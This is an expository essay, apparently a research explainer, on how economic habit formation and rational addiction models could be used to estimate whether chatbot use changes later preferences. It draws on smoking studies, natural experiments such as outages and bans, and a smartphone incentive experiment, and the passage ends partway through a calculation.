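# Estimating how chatbot use changes later preferences with habit formation models

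## Habit stock, self-control and what "preference change" can mean

In economics, a habit formation model describes demand for a good when past consumption changes how much a person values consuming it now. Economists have used such models for cigarettes, alcohol, exercise and social media. Chatbots are a natural next candidate, if only because so many people use them often. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over repeated sessions, cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults report using AI daily. No published study appears to have fitted a full habit model to chatbot data yet.

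Suppose a person uses a chatbot every day in March and uses it more in April. Did the March use cause the increase, and if so, did it change the person's preferences or only their behaviour?

The pattern is common. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of users become more active over time. It credits better models and newly discovered uses, and its explanation does not include habit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and found that people who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using chatbots at the follow-up, with an odds ratio of 1.95. One would expect this result if intensive use builds a habit, but just as much if some people have always liked companion chatbots more than others do.

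### The habit stock

A habit model condenses a person's past use into one number, the habit stock: a running total that decays as time passes. Write s(t) for the stock at the start of week t and x(t) for use during that week, counted, say, in conversations. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment on smartphone and social media use, let the stock evolve as

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t))

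where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. It is the share of the old stock and of this week's use that survives into next week. If ρ is 0, last week leaves no trace. If ρ is close to 1, use from months ago still counts. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), had used the same equation for smoking, with ρ written as one minus a depreciation rate.

The stock matters only if it affects what a person wants. Reinforcement is the property that a larger stock raises the value of one more unit of use now. In the utility function that Allcott and colleagues adopt, reinforcement is a term ζ·x·s with ζ positive. A second term, (η/2)·x² with η negative, makes each further unit of use worth less than the one before. Someone who chooses the best level of use for this week alone, with no thought for later weeks, will then follow a simple rule:

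x = a + k·s

Here k equals ζ/(−η), the strength of reinforcement relative to how fast the person tires of the product, and a collects everything else, such as the price and how useful the chatbot is. The utility function also contains a term φ·s, the direct effect of the stock on well-being, which may be positive or negative. This term drops out of the rule, so a habit that leaves such a person worse off can produce the same usage as one that leaves them better off.

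With a = 10, k = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the habit stock stays constant from week to week at s = 7.5, and use is steady at x = 17.5. Suppose something then raises use by ten conversations in a single week.

| Week | Stock at start | Use | Excess over 17.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the push) | 7.5 | 27.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 20.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8.58 | 18.58 | 1.08 |

After the first week, the excess shrinks by 40% each week. It would shrink by 70% if the stock only decayed, but the extra use in week 1 partly refills it. The ten extra conversations lead to about 7.5 more in total over all later weeks.

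The same numbers reproduce the case of March and April. A newcomer starts with an empty stock and has 10 conversations in the first week, then 13, 14.8 and 15.88, or about 54 in all. The next four weeks bring about 68. Use rises by a quarter although nothing about the chatbot or the person's circumstances has changed. With a much larger k (above about 2.3, given this ρ), use would keep climbing without levelling off. That possibility is central to *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), which models consumers who foresee how use today changes their later demand and plan accordingly.

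The pattern in the table, in which more use in one period leads to more use in the next, is called adjacent complementarity. Becker and Murphy took the idea from Ryder and Heal, who in 1973 asked how consumption at one date affects the relative appeal of consumption at other dates. Biswas, in *A Note on Complementarity Over Time*, recounts the example that prompted them. A guest invited to a big dinner eats a heavier breakfast and a lighter lunch, so dinner complements the distant meal and displaces the adjacent one. With habits, consumption complements consumption in the adjacent period instead. Biswas complained that under Ryder and Heal's definition, breakfast may or may not complement supper depending on whether one compares it with lunch or with tea. Becker and Murphy's version avoids this problem because it depends only on whether consuming more now leads the same person to consume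 more later.

### Looking ahead, and failing to follow the plan

The rule x = a + k·s describes myopic habit, in which a person responds to the habit stock they have and ignores the stock they are building. A forward-looking person considers both. If they learn that a subscription will double in price next month, they cut back today because a habit built now will be expensive to keep up later. Some people may fall in between, knowing that a habit is forming but still acting as if their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Economists call this projection bias.

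Foresight also weakens the link between reinforcement and behaviour. For a myopic person, any reinforcement produces adjacent complementarity. A forward-looking person may feel a stronger pull as the stock grows and yet hold back, because each addition to the stock does more future damage than the last. Gruber and Köszegi derive the exact condition for adjacent complementarity in a person who plans consistently: reinforcement must exceed the rate at which the marginal value of the stock falls, multiplied by δρ²/(1 − δρ²), where δ is the weight on next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.99 and the fast decay of the example (ρ = 0.3), the multiplier is only about 0.1. With ρ = 0.9 it is about 4, so a far-sighted person has more reason to resist habits that last longer.

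Time inconsistency means choosing differently in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. The usual formula comes from Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), which gives the present a weight of 1 and the following periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The parameter δ measures ordinary patience, and a β below 1 reduces the weight of every future period relative to the present.

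A hypothetical example shows the effect, using Laibson's illustrative values of β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. A student could draft an essay herself on Monday, which would take 10 units of effort and gain her 14 units in skill on Tuesday. On Sunday both days are in the future, so the effort weighs 5.9 and the gain 8.2, and she plans to write the draft. On Monday the effort is immediate and weighs the full 10, while the gain weighs 8.3. She hands the essay to the chatbot, although only the date has changed since Sunday.

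Gruber and Köszegi add present-biased discounting to a habit model and distinguish naive people, who expect to carry out their plans, from sophisticated people, who know they won't. A sophisticated student might pay for an app that locks the chatbot on Monday evenings, which a time-consistent student would have no use for. In their condition for adjacent complementarity, a β below 1 lowers the multiplier proportionally, so a present-biased person forms a habit at a lower level of reinforcement.

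### Addiction in economics and in the clinic

For Becker and Murphy, a person is potentially addicted to a good whenever consuming more of it now raises their later consumption. By this definition, people can be potentially addicted to jogging or religion, and so is the chatbot user in the table. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction more narrowly, as habit formation combined with self-control problems, which means that people consume more than they would have chosen beforehand. In their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026), they add that habit formation alone need not make anyone worse off, since it could reflect learning or an investment that pays off. A programmer who relies on a chatbot more each month because she has learned what it is good for has formed a habit but is not addicted by their definition.

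Clinicians start from harm when they define addiction. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reserves "addiction" for a severe and persistent pattern with loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite bad consequences. "Problematic use" involves distress or impaired functioning, while "dependence" can mean a felt need for the chatbot without loss of control or clear impairment. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5-TR and the ICD-11, includes a disorder of chatbot use, though both include gambling disorder. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports that a review of 12 studies found too little evidence to show a distinct behavioural addiction.

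The economic and clinical vocabularies overlap, since loss of control resembles a self-control problem, but they are not interchangeable. A person can meet the economic definition by using a chatbot twenty minutes a day more than planned, without harming their work, sleep or friendships. Frequent use is also weak evidence of dependence in the clinical sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, includes rating guidelines under which a user who can function normally when the AI is unavailable has no dependency, however much they use it.

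Survey research on chatbots defines its terms more loosely. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that some treat dependence and addiction as synonyms while others distinguish them. Most of the studies surveyed people only once. A high "AI dependence" score from such a survey is therefore not an estimate of k or β and should not be used as one in a habit model.

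### Whose preference, and for what?

"Preference" is an even looser term. It can mean demand for the chatbot itself, that is, how much a person wants to use it at a given price and in given circumstances. Habit models describe this demand directly, but people disagree about whether to call a change in it a preference change, because in Becker and Murphy's account the underlying tastes stay fixed and only the habit stock changes.

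"Preference change" may also refer to a change in whether people turn to a chatbot or to another person for the same need, such as advice about a rash, a contract or a quarrel. Records of chatbot use show only the times people chose the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot ten more health questions might otherwise have asked a sister who is a nurse, or might not have asked anyone. To model this substitution in the notation above, researchers would have to add a term in which the chatbot stock s lowers the value of human help h, and they can't estimate that term without observing h.

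In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. People in the fourteen-day group later described how their social lives had changed, and 7.7% of their answers mentioned turning to others for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. So for some needs, people and chatbots are substitutes. This doesn't show whether earlier chatbot use had shifted the choice, because a person whose preferences had never changed would also ask a colleague while the study's software was blocking the chatbot.

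The widest meaning of "preference change" covers tastes and values on other matters, such as political opinions, taste in books, or how much a person minds doing tedious work. The habit stock equation does not include these. A researcher could add an equation in which some attitude depends on s, but would then have to measure that attitude, ideally both before and after the chatbot use. The content of conversations is a poor substitute for this measurement, because someone who begins asking about Buddhism may have changed their outlook or may have enrolled in a course.

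### Identification and instruments

Even for demand, the simplest of these, a long record of use may not be enough. Economists say that data identify a parameter if a researcher with unlimited data of that kind could work out its value. Small samples cause imprecision, a different problem that more data will fix.

The newcomer's weekly use of 10, 13, 14.8 and 15.88 conversations could also come from someone with no habit at all (k = 0) whose a rises through the same values. Her a would rise if the chatbot became more useful to her every week, because the company improves it or because she keeps finding new things to do with it. Similarly, two people whose use has levelled off at 17.5 conversations may differ in that one has a = 10 and k = 1 and the other has a = 17.5 and k = 0. The first owes part of his use to his own past use, which economists call state dependence, while the second simply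 likes the product more, which is a case of heterogeneity between people. Observing their steady use for another ten years would not show which is which.

An outside push would distinguish these two steady users. If both had ten extra conversations in one week, the man with the habit would have 3 extra the week after and 1.8 the week after that, while the other would have none. We can also calculate the parameters from the first man's response. Three extra conversations for ten means that k·ρ = 0.3, and the later shrinkage by a factor of 0.6 means that ρ + k·ρ = 0.6, so ρ = 0.3 and k = 1.

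However, the push must be an instrument, meaning something that shifts current use and affects the outcome of interest, here later use, only through that shift. An exam may not qualify, because a second exam could follow next week and raise use again even without habit. Good instruments are scarce. Gruber and Köszegi discuss a 1994 study of smoking that used next year's cigarette price as an instrument for next year's smoking, to test whether smokers look ahead. They object that if taxes drift upward in states where smoking is already falling, next year's price will be correlated with this year's smoking even if no smoker looks ahead.

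Chatbot companies run experiments constantly, but many of these would fail as instruments for a different reason. An intervention that changes the product and stays in place cannot separate the effect of past use from the effect of the current product. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot took on a warmer, more relational persona for 18 days. The persona raised the number of sessions by 3.4% in the first six days, 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six. A growing habit stock could explain this pattern, but the persona was still in place in the last six days, and users may have come back more often because they had come to enjoy it or because it suited them better the longer they knew it. A temporary payment or block comes closer to isolating the effect of past use, because use can be measured after it ends.

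Researchers disagree about how to proceed. Some think providers' usage records are enough to estimate a habit model when combined with price changes or other outside events that shift use. Others think researchers must create the shift themselves, by paying randomly chosen people to use a chatbot less for a while and fitting the model to what they do during and after the payments. A third group thinks a model of use can at best explain use, so researchers should measure preference changes directly, by asking people questions and offering them choices before and after.

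## The case for estimating a habit model from usage records

Usage records can cover far more people than experiments, and for longer. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in 2025, according to Slashdot, whose figures come from a study with access to OpenAI's internal data. By spring 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to analyse more than 3 million conversations and followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months, while the accompanying randomised trial had 981 participants and lasted 28 days. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues was even smaller and shorter.

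Large samples matter because the lasting effect of a habit can be small. In the earlier example, ten extra conversations in one week left an excess of about one conversation three weeks later. Suppose weekly use varies across people with a standard deviation of 20 conversations. In an experiment with 300 people in each group, the difference between groups would have a standard error of about 1.6, so an excess of one conversation would be too small to detect reliably. With a million people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.03. Long records also help, because a one-month experiment can't show whether a habit fades over half a year or never fades.

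The other advantage is a theory with definite predictions, some of them surprising.

### Becker and Murphy's model

In Becker and Murphy's model, a person's utility at each moment depends on their current use of the addictive good, their habit stock (which Becker and Murphy call "consumption capital") and their consumption of everything else. The person can spend money to make the stock decay faster or more slowly. The stock can also affect earnings, as heavy drinking would for an airline pilot. The person chooses a lifetime path of use that maximises the discounted sum of utility, given their wealth and what they can earn.

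On the best path, the value of one more unit of use equals its full price, which is the market price plus the money value of any later harm, or minus that of any later benefit, that the unit causes by adding to the stock of past use. The full price is therefore above the market price for a harmful good and below it for a beneficial one. Even a free chatbot has a full price above zero for a student who expects using it to make her less fluent in writing essays, but because that loss comes later, she will count it as almost nothing if she cares little about the future. This is why Becker and Murphy expect present-oriented people to be drawn to harmful habits, and future-oriented people to beneficial ones such as jogging.

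Use may settle at a steady state, where it just replaces the part of the stock that decays. Strong reinforcement makes a steady state unstable, so a small deviation from it grows. Becker and Murphy suppose that reinforcement weakens as the stock becomes large, which can produce a low, unstable steady state and a high, stable one. The low one acts as a threshold. A person whose stock is just below it drifts towards abstention, while a person just above it drifts up to heavy use. If so, few people should remain light users of a strongly addictive good. Becker and Murphy give the examples of cigarettes and cocaine, where consumption clusters near zero and at a much higher level.

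A temporary event can push someone past the threshold permanently. Becker and Murphy give the example of American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most quit after coming home, but many did not. A month of writing a thesis with a chatbot could conceivably have a similar effect, and a provider's records would cover both that month and the years after it.

When a habit is strong, people in this model quit abruptly. Present and future use are then such close complements that someone who plans to use little next year has hardly any reason for moderate use today and does best to stop at once. The model needs a second stock to produce bingeing. In Becker and Murphy's example of overeating, a taste for eating builds up and fades quickly, while weight builds up slowly and reduces the desire to eat. Eating rises with the taste for it, falls once enough weight has built up, and rises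 again once enough weight is lost. Chatbot use might go through similar cycles if people came to like a chatbot quickly and tired of its style slowly.

The predictions about price matter most for estimation. A permanent price rise reduces current use more than a temporary one does, because a person who expects to use less later has less reason to maintain the stock now. The effect of a permanent rise then grows as the stock runs down. An announced rise reduces use before it takes effect, as in the example of the subscription that will double in price.

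### An equation with past and future use

A simple version of the model leads to an equation that researchers can estimate. Let the habit stock consist of last week's use alone, so that s(t) = x(t−1), and let utility in week t, net of what the person pays, be

a·x(t) + (η/2)·x(t)² + ζ·x(t)·s(t) + φ·s(t) + (σ/2)·s(t)² − p(t)·x(t)

η, ζ and φ have the same meanings as before, and p(t) is the price of a conversation. σ is zero or negative, and when it is negative, each addition to the stock does more damage than the last. All terms are at most quadratic, so the solution is linear.

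One more conversation in week t changes utility in two weeks. In week t it adds a + η·x(t) + ζ·x(t−1) − p(t). In week t+1, when x(t) has become the stock, it adds φ + σ·x(t) + ζ·x(t+1), which the person multiplies by the discount factor δ. Someone who plans consistently chooses x(t) so that the two effects sum to zero. Solving for x(t) gives

x(t) = constant + θ·x(t−1) + δθ·x(t+1) − b·p(t)

where b = 1/(−η − δσ) and θ = ζ·b.

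The coefficient on past use, θ, is positive if there is reinforcement and zero if there is none. The coefficient on price, b, is the direct effect of a price change when use in the neighbouring weeks stays the same. Future use also has a coefficient because people plan. A person who expects to use the chatbot heavily next week gains more from starting that week with a large stock, and so uses it more now. The same reinforcement, ζ, links this week's use to last week's and to next week's, but the person discounts the link to next week by δ. The coefficient on future use divided by the coefficient on past use should therefore equal the discount factor, δ.

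Researchers can use this ratio to check the model. It should be slightly below 1 with annual data, perhaps 0.95, and even closer to 1 with weekly data. If it is zero, people are forming habits myopically. Researchers still can't estimate welfare, just as they couldn't under the myopic rule, because φ enters only through the constant.

If the stock decays more slowly, last week's and next week's prices also enter the equation with positive signs. Someone who used the chatbot as much as usual last week despite a high price must have had a large stock, which also raises use this week. The ratio of the two use coefficients is still δ.

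The table shows the predicted drop in a heavy user's conversations after a price rise whose direct effect is 10 fewer conversations a week, assuming θ = 0.4 and δ = 0.99.

| Price rise | Week before | First week | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, unannounced | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| One week, announced a week ahead | 6 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Permanent, unannounced | 0 | 25 | 49 |

A myopic user with the same direct response would cut back by 10 in the first week in all three cases and make no change in the week before. Researchers could tell these two users apart with good usage records and some variation in price.

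### The estimates for cigarettes

Economists first estimated this equation with data on smoking. Regressing present smoking on past and future smoking would inflate both coefficients, because a long spell of stress raises smoking in several consecutive years. Using prices in other years as instruments can avoid this bias. In the simple version of the model, last year's price affects this year's smoking only by changing last year's smoking, so it can serve as an instrument for past smoking. Next year's price can likewise serve as an instrument for future smoking.

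In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found that lower past and future prices tend to raise current smoking, as the model predicts. They estimated that the price elasticity (the percentage change in consumption for a 1% change in price) is almost twice as large in the long run as in the short run.

*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka 1990, published in a journal in 1991) was the first study to test the model on individuals. It used data from a US health survey of 1976 to 1980, with 14,305 people in the main sample. Chaloupka matched each person to local cigarette prices, accounted for cheaper cigarettes across nearby borders, and used prices and taxes from four years before to four years after as instruments. In the simplest specification, the coefficient was 0.486 on past smoking and 0.338 on future smoking. Long-run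 price elasticities for the full sample ranged from −0.27 to −0.38, so a permanent 10% price rise would eventually reduce smoking by about 3 to 4%. An ordinary demand equation that ignored addiction gave an elasticity close to zero on the same survey. An earlier version of Becker and colleagues' study, using data on US states from 1956 to 1985, had produced larger elasticities of −0.51 to −0.80.

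Chaloupka's past and future coefficients imply that about 39% of the long-run effect of a price rise occurs in the first year. They also imply a discount factor of 0.70, as if smokers valued next year 30% less than this year. This suggests they are very impatient, but the estimate is imprecise. The past coefficient is about three and a half times its standard error, while the future coefficient is less than twice its standard error, so Chaloupka's evidence for habit is much stronger than the evidence for foresight.

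The results also differed by education. Among people who had not finished high school, the coefficients were 0.697 on past smoking and 0.050 on future smoking, which looks like myopic habit. Among those who had finished, both were 0.471, as if they did not discount the future. The less educated group responded strongly to price in the long run, with an elasticity of about −0.6, while the more educated group did not respond. Chaloupka considered this consistent with the theory, in which the market price matters more to people who give little weight to later harm. That may be right, but the implied discount factors of 0.07 and 1 could also arise if the future coefficient were mostly noise. Later researchers ran similar regressions on milk consumption and also found apparent addiction.

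Part of the difficulty was that the equation needs three consecutive years of smoking data, and the survey covered only two. For most people who had been smoking two years earlier, Chaloupka had to fill in the missing year with the most they had ever smoked. A chatbot provider would not have this gap because it has the date of every message, and it could estimate the equation by day, week or month for the same people over several years.

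### What could take the place of a price

A provider's records usually lack a price for each message, because most people use the chatbot for free or pay a fixed monthly subscription. Requests through programming interfaces do have a price per token (a short piece of text). *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the intermediary OpenRouter, found that total demand responds little to price. But much of that demand comes from companies and software developers, whose programs can send many requests without anyone forming a habit.

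The price in the model can be something other than money. Chaloupka counts health risks and legal penalties as part of the price of an addictive good, and a chatbot user might face a delay or a limit. Any such burden could work, provided it qualifies as an instrument. For each main candidate, the table shows whether it also changes the product and whether users expect it.

| Candidate | Does it change the product? | Do users expect it? |
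|---|---|---|
| Message cap | No if service stops at the cap, yes if users get a weaker model | Yes, once they know the limit |
| Change of plan or subscription price | Often, because features move between plans | Usually |
| Slow responses | Yes, while they last | Rarely |
| Outage | Only while it lasts | No |
| National block | Not directly | Sometimes |
| Retirement or update of a model | Yes | Often |
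| Exclusion of minors | They lose the service | Yes, if announced |

Message caps are the closest thing to a price, because the marginal price of a message is zero up to the cap and then jumps. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) describes three kinds of cap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has had weekly limits since August 2025 and stops when a user reaches them. ChatGPT moves users to a less capable model, and GitHub Copilot charges for further use. Introducing a cap creates a natural experiment because it restricts the heaviest users and does not affect those well below it.

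But the cap also distorts the records used to measure habit. Researchers can't see how much capped users wanted to use the chatbot. If the cap resets every Monday, heavy use on Tuesday leaves less for Friday, whereas a habit would make later use heavier. Gomes also expects some people to rush to use up their remaining allowance before it resets, much as insured patients bring forward treatment once it costs them nothing extra.

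Changes to plans affect more people. Gomes lists several, including new prices for Anthropic's business customers in November 2025 and a 30% price rise at the Chinese company Zhipu. However, a higher subscription fee mainly affects whether people subscribe, and the provider can't observe what those who leave do next. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes a survey of 69 paying ChatGPT users about a hypothetical 25% price rise. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. A user who switched and a user who gave up AI would look the same in OpenAI's records, although the one who switched could keep up a chatbot habit.

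Outages avoid many of these problems. They are unexpected and temporary, and the chatbot is usually the same afterwards. They are also frequent. One on 19 July 2026 affected users in Europe, India, Japan, Ukraine and the US, according to the OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026).

Financial economists have used outages to study what happens when investors lose access to chatbots. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during them, according to SMU, their university in Singapore. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) used 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024. LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, describes a 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that adds outages of Claude and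 Gemini. These studies confirm that outages change behaviour at the time, but they measure trading. A habit study would need data on how much the same people used the chatbot in the following days and weeks. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* is closer to the subject because it treats the December 2024 ChatGPT outage as a natural experiment on reliance, but it is based on Reddit discussions.

A habit study based on outages would have to detect a very small effect. A four-hour outage takes up 2.4% of a week, so the user in the earlier example, who has 17.5 conversations a week, would have about 0.4 fewer. Habit would then reduce the following week's use by about 0.1 conversations. Only a dataset with very many users could show this, which is an argument for usage records. Even then, people who come back to finish postponed work would increase later use, pushing the estimate in the other direction.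 The timing of outages is also a problem. ICTbusiness reports that disruptions to Claude in early 2026 clustered around surges in demand and new model releases, when use would have changed anyway. Using slow responses instead of outages has the same problem, because a service is often slow when many people want to use it.

National blocks last longer, such as Italy's block of ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with developers elsewhere. The Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Some Italians got around the block with virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, so the effect of losing access was probably larger.

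Four weeks without a chatbot would be a strong test of the habit model. In the example, the habit stock would fall from 7.5 to almost zero. A user with the habit would then return at about 10 conversations a week and climb to 13 and then 15, as a newcomer does. A user without a habit would return to 17.5 immediately. OpenAI could look for this pattern in its records from May 2023, which no published study appears to have done. The comparison would be imperfect because ChatGPT was only a few months old, use was growing everywhere, and users of private networks would be hard to identify.

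Updates to a model are a poorer substitute for a price, because they change the product people may have grown attached to. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning, and negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. After OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%. Many users plainly felt a loss, but if they also used the chatbot less afterwards, the reason might be that they liked the new version less. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examines demand on OpenRouter around the release of new models. Its approach also requires assuming that nothing else of similar importance happened at the same time, and that the release did not draw people to the platform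 or away from it.

Character.AI's exclusion of minors offers a more promising comparison. In November 2025 the company stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. They could return when they turned 18, which meant a wait of weeks for some and years for others. If use builds a habit, those who were away longer should chat less when they first return. Slightly older users, whom the rule never affected, could show how use was changing for other reasons. Researchers would still have to account for users who gave false ages and teenagers who moved to another companion app while they waited.

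The changes that best reveal the effect of past use, such as unexpected outages, help little in estimating the future coefficient, because users don't cut back in advance of something they don't expect. To estimate foresight, researchers need a change that users know about beforehand, such as a new plan, a retirement date or an age limit, but these tend to change the product as well. Usage records therefore seem better suited to showing that a habit exists than to showing whether people plan for it.

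Even the simpler task depends heavily on how the provider made its past decisions. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) warns that historical records are usually insufficient for learning how price affects demand, because companies chose their prices and products based on what they expected users to pay. It recommends at least one period in which the company varies its offers at random. A provider that once raised its message cap for a random share of users, and later restored the original cap, would already have the data it needs to estimate the effect of past use.

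## The case for randomised incentives combined with a habit model

Researchers who cannot run experiments inside a chatbot company can create random variation by offering to pay randomly chosen people to use a product less for a few weeks. The people who get the offer and those who don't will on average have the same tastes, jobs and circumstances. If a gap in use remains after the payments end, the offer must have caused it, most obviously by lowering use during the paid weeks.

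The fullest example is Allcott and colleagues' 2020 experiment on social media and web browsing on smartphones. They estimated k and ρ from the size of the after-effect and how fast it faded, much as in the earlier example of the two steady chatbot users.

### A payment and a time limit

Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps combined.

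A random quarter of the participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over 20 days, up to $150. An hour a day for 20 days is 20 hours, so the offer paid $2.50 for each hour given up. Participants learned of the offer three weeks before it took effect, which tested their foresight.

Separately, a random 60% of participants got a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. Setting limits was optional and unpaid. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people could not raise it on impulse. Most could extend their time on the same day, but many of these had to wait up to 20 minutes first.

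In surveys every three weeks, participants predicted their own use, with a small reward for accuracy. They also chose between various sums of money and either the bonus or the limit feature. A few participants received what they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

### Use after the payments ended

The table shows how much less the group with the bonus used the apps than the group without it.

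| Weeks | Status of the bonus | Difference in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Announced | 5 minutes less |
| 7–9 | In force | 56 minutes less |
| 10–12 | Over | 19 minutes less |
| 13–15 | Over | 12 minutes less |

The 56-minute reduction was 39% of the other group's use. About a third of it remained in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and about a fifth in the three weeks after that. A person without a habit would have returned to the old level as soon as the payments stopped.

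An experiment without payments found a similar after-effect. In *Demand for Digital Attention*, Aridor (2021) blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones. People who lost access to Instagram for two weeks used it less after the block ended.

The evidence for foresight is much weaker. The 5-minute reduction before the bonus began was only marginally significant, and most of it came in the first half of the waiting period, whereas someone planning ahead would cut back most just before the paid weeks. Allcott and colleagues therefore used only the second half, when the reduction was about 2 minutes. Their model implies that fully forward-looking people would have cut back by about 16 minutes, so the actual response was 12% of the prediction (11% in the paper's first version). Counting the whole waiting period raises the response to roughly a third of the prediction, so the estimate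 of inattention depends considerably on which period is used.

Participants knew that their use was habit-forming. Before the bonus began, they predicted on average that it would cut their use by 52 minutes, and they expected part of the reduction to last. But they hardly acted on this knowledge, which fits projection bias.

People may plan ahead more for other habits. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) gave households in rural India soap dispensers with sensors and told some of them that monitoring of their handwashing would begin later. Those households washed their hands more before the monitoring began. They may have found it easier to plan for a habit they wanted than for one that passed the time. Chatbot use could be either kind of habit, so a chatbot study would need its own test of foresight.

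The limit feature reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In the last three weeks, 78% of the people who had the feature still had limits that would have restricted their original use. When asked to choose between the feature and money, participants gave up $4.20 on average to keep it for three weeks, a sign that they knew they had a self-control problem.

People also underestimated how much they would use the apps. Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits used them for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though each survey had reminded them of their recent use just before asking for a prediction.

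### From the results to the parameters

To interpret these results, Allcott and colleagues add temptation to the habit model. The habit stock follows the equation given earlier, s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t)), with x now measured in hours a day and t in three-week periods. Seen in advance, the utility of a period is

(η/2)·x² + ζ·x·s + φ·s + (ξ − p)·x

where ξ is the appeal of the apps apart from habit and p is the price of an hour. At the moment of choice, people act as if there were an additional term γ·x. The parameter γ is temptation, measured in dollars per hour: the extra value that an hour on the apps seems to have when the phone is in one's hand. It plays the same role as a β below 1 in Laibson's formula but is easier to estimate. Before the moment comes, people expect a temptation of γ̃, which is zero for someone fully naive and equal to γ for someone fully aware of the problem.

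Modelling inattention to habit requires another parameter. In their first version, Allcott and colleagues used a perceived ρ, the value of ρ that people's choices imply they assume. They estimated it at 0.05, while the actual ρ was 0.30, so people acted as if only about 16% of the habit existed. The later version uses a projection bias parameter, α. At α = 1 people choose as if their habit stock will never change, and at α = 0 they fully account for its changes. The estimate of 0.90 means that people took about 10% of the habit into account.

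Because this is so close to complete inattention, the main calculations set α to 1. People then choose

x = (ξ + γ − p + ζ·s)/(−η)

This is the myopic rule x = a + k·s, with k = ζ/(−η) as before. Appeal (ξ) and temptation (γ) enter it only as the sum ξ + γ, so usage records alone can't separate them. The experiment can separate them because the limits act on γ but not on ξ.

| Result | What it identifies | Estimate |
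|---|---|---|
| Fading of the bonus effect from 56 to 19 to 12 minutes | ρ and k | 0.30 and 1.15 |
| 56 minutes given up for $2.50 an hour | η | −2.68 |
| k and η together | ζ | 3.08 |
| Small response to the announcement | α | 0.90 |
| 24 minutes less in the first three weeks with limits | γ | $1.09 an hour |
| Predictions 6 minutes too low | γ − γ̃ | $0.27 an hour |

The dollar figures are based on how much the price reduced use. A price of $2.50 reduced use by 0.93 hours a day, so a price of $2.68 would reduce it by one hour, which gives η = −2.68. The limits reduced use by 0.405 hours at first, as much as a price of 0.405 × 2.68 = $1.09 would. If the limits remove all temptation, γ is $1.09. The same calculation for the 6-minute error gives $0.27, so participants failed to foresee about a quarter of their temptation.

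Participants' choices about money offer a rough check on γ. In this model, people overuse the apps by 24 minutes a day, and the loss per hour rises from zero on the first of those minutes to $1.09 on the last. The loss averages about 55 cents per hour of overuse, which comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. That is close to the $4.20 that participants gave up for three weeks with the limit feature.

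The table leaves out φ, the direct effect of the habit stock on well-being, which neither the experiment nor usage records can reveal. After months of lighter use, people might enjoy the calm or miss their friends, and neither would show up in k or ρ.

### From 22 minutes to 48

The limits reduced use immediately, and the model implies a larger reduction in the long run because lower use today shrinks the habit stock that drives later use. A simplified calculation with rounded numbers, in which people ignore the future, shows why.

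The bonus cut use by 56 minutes. By the start of the next period, this had lowered the habit stock by 56ρ, and a stock lower by that amount reduces use by 56kρ. The observed reduction was 19 minutes, so

kρ = 19/56 ≈ 0.34

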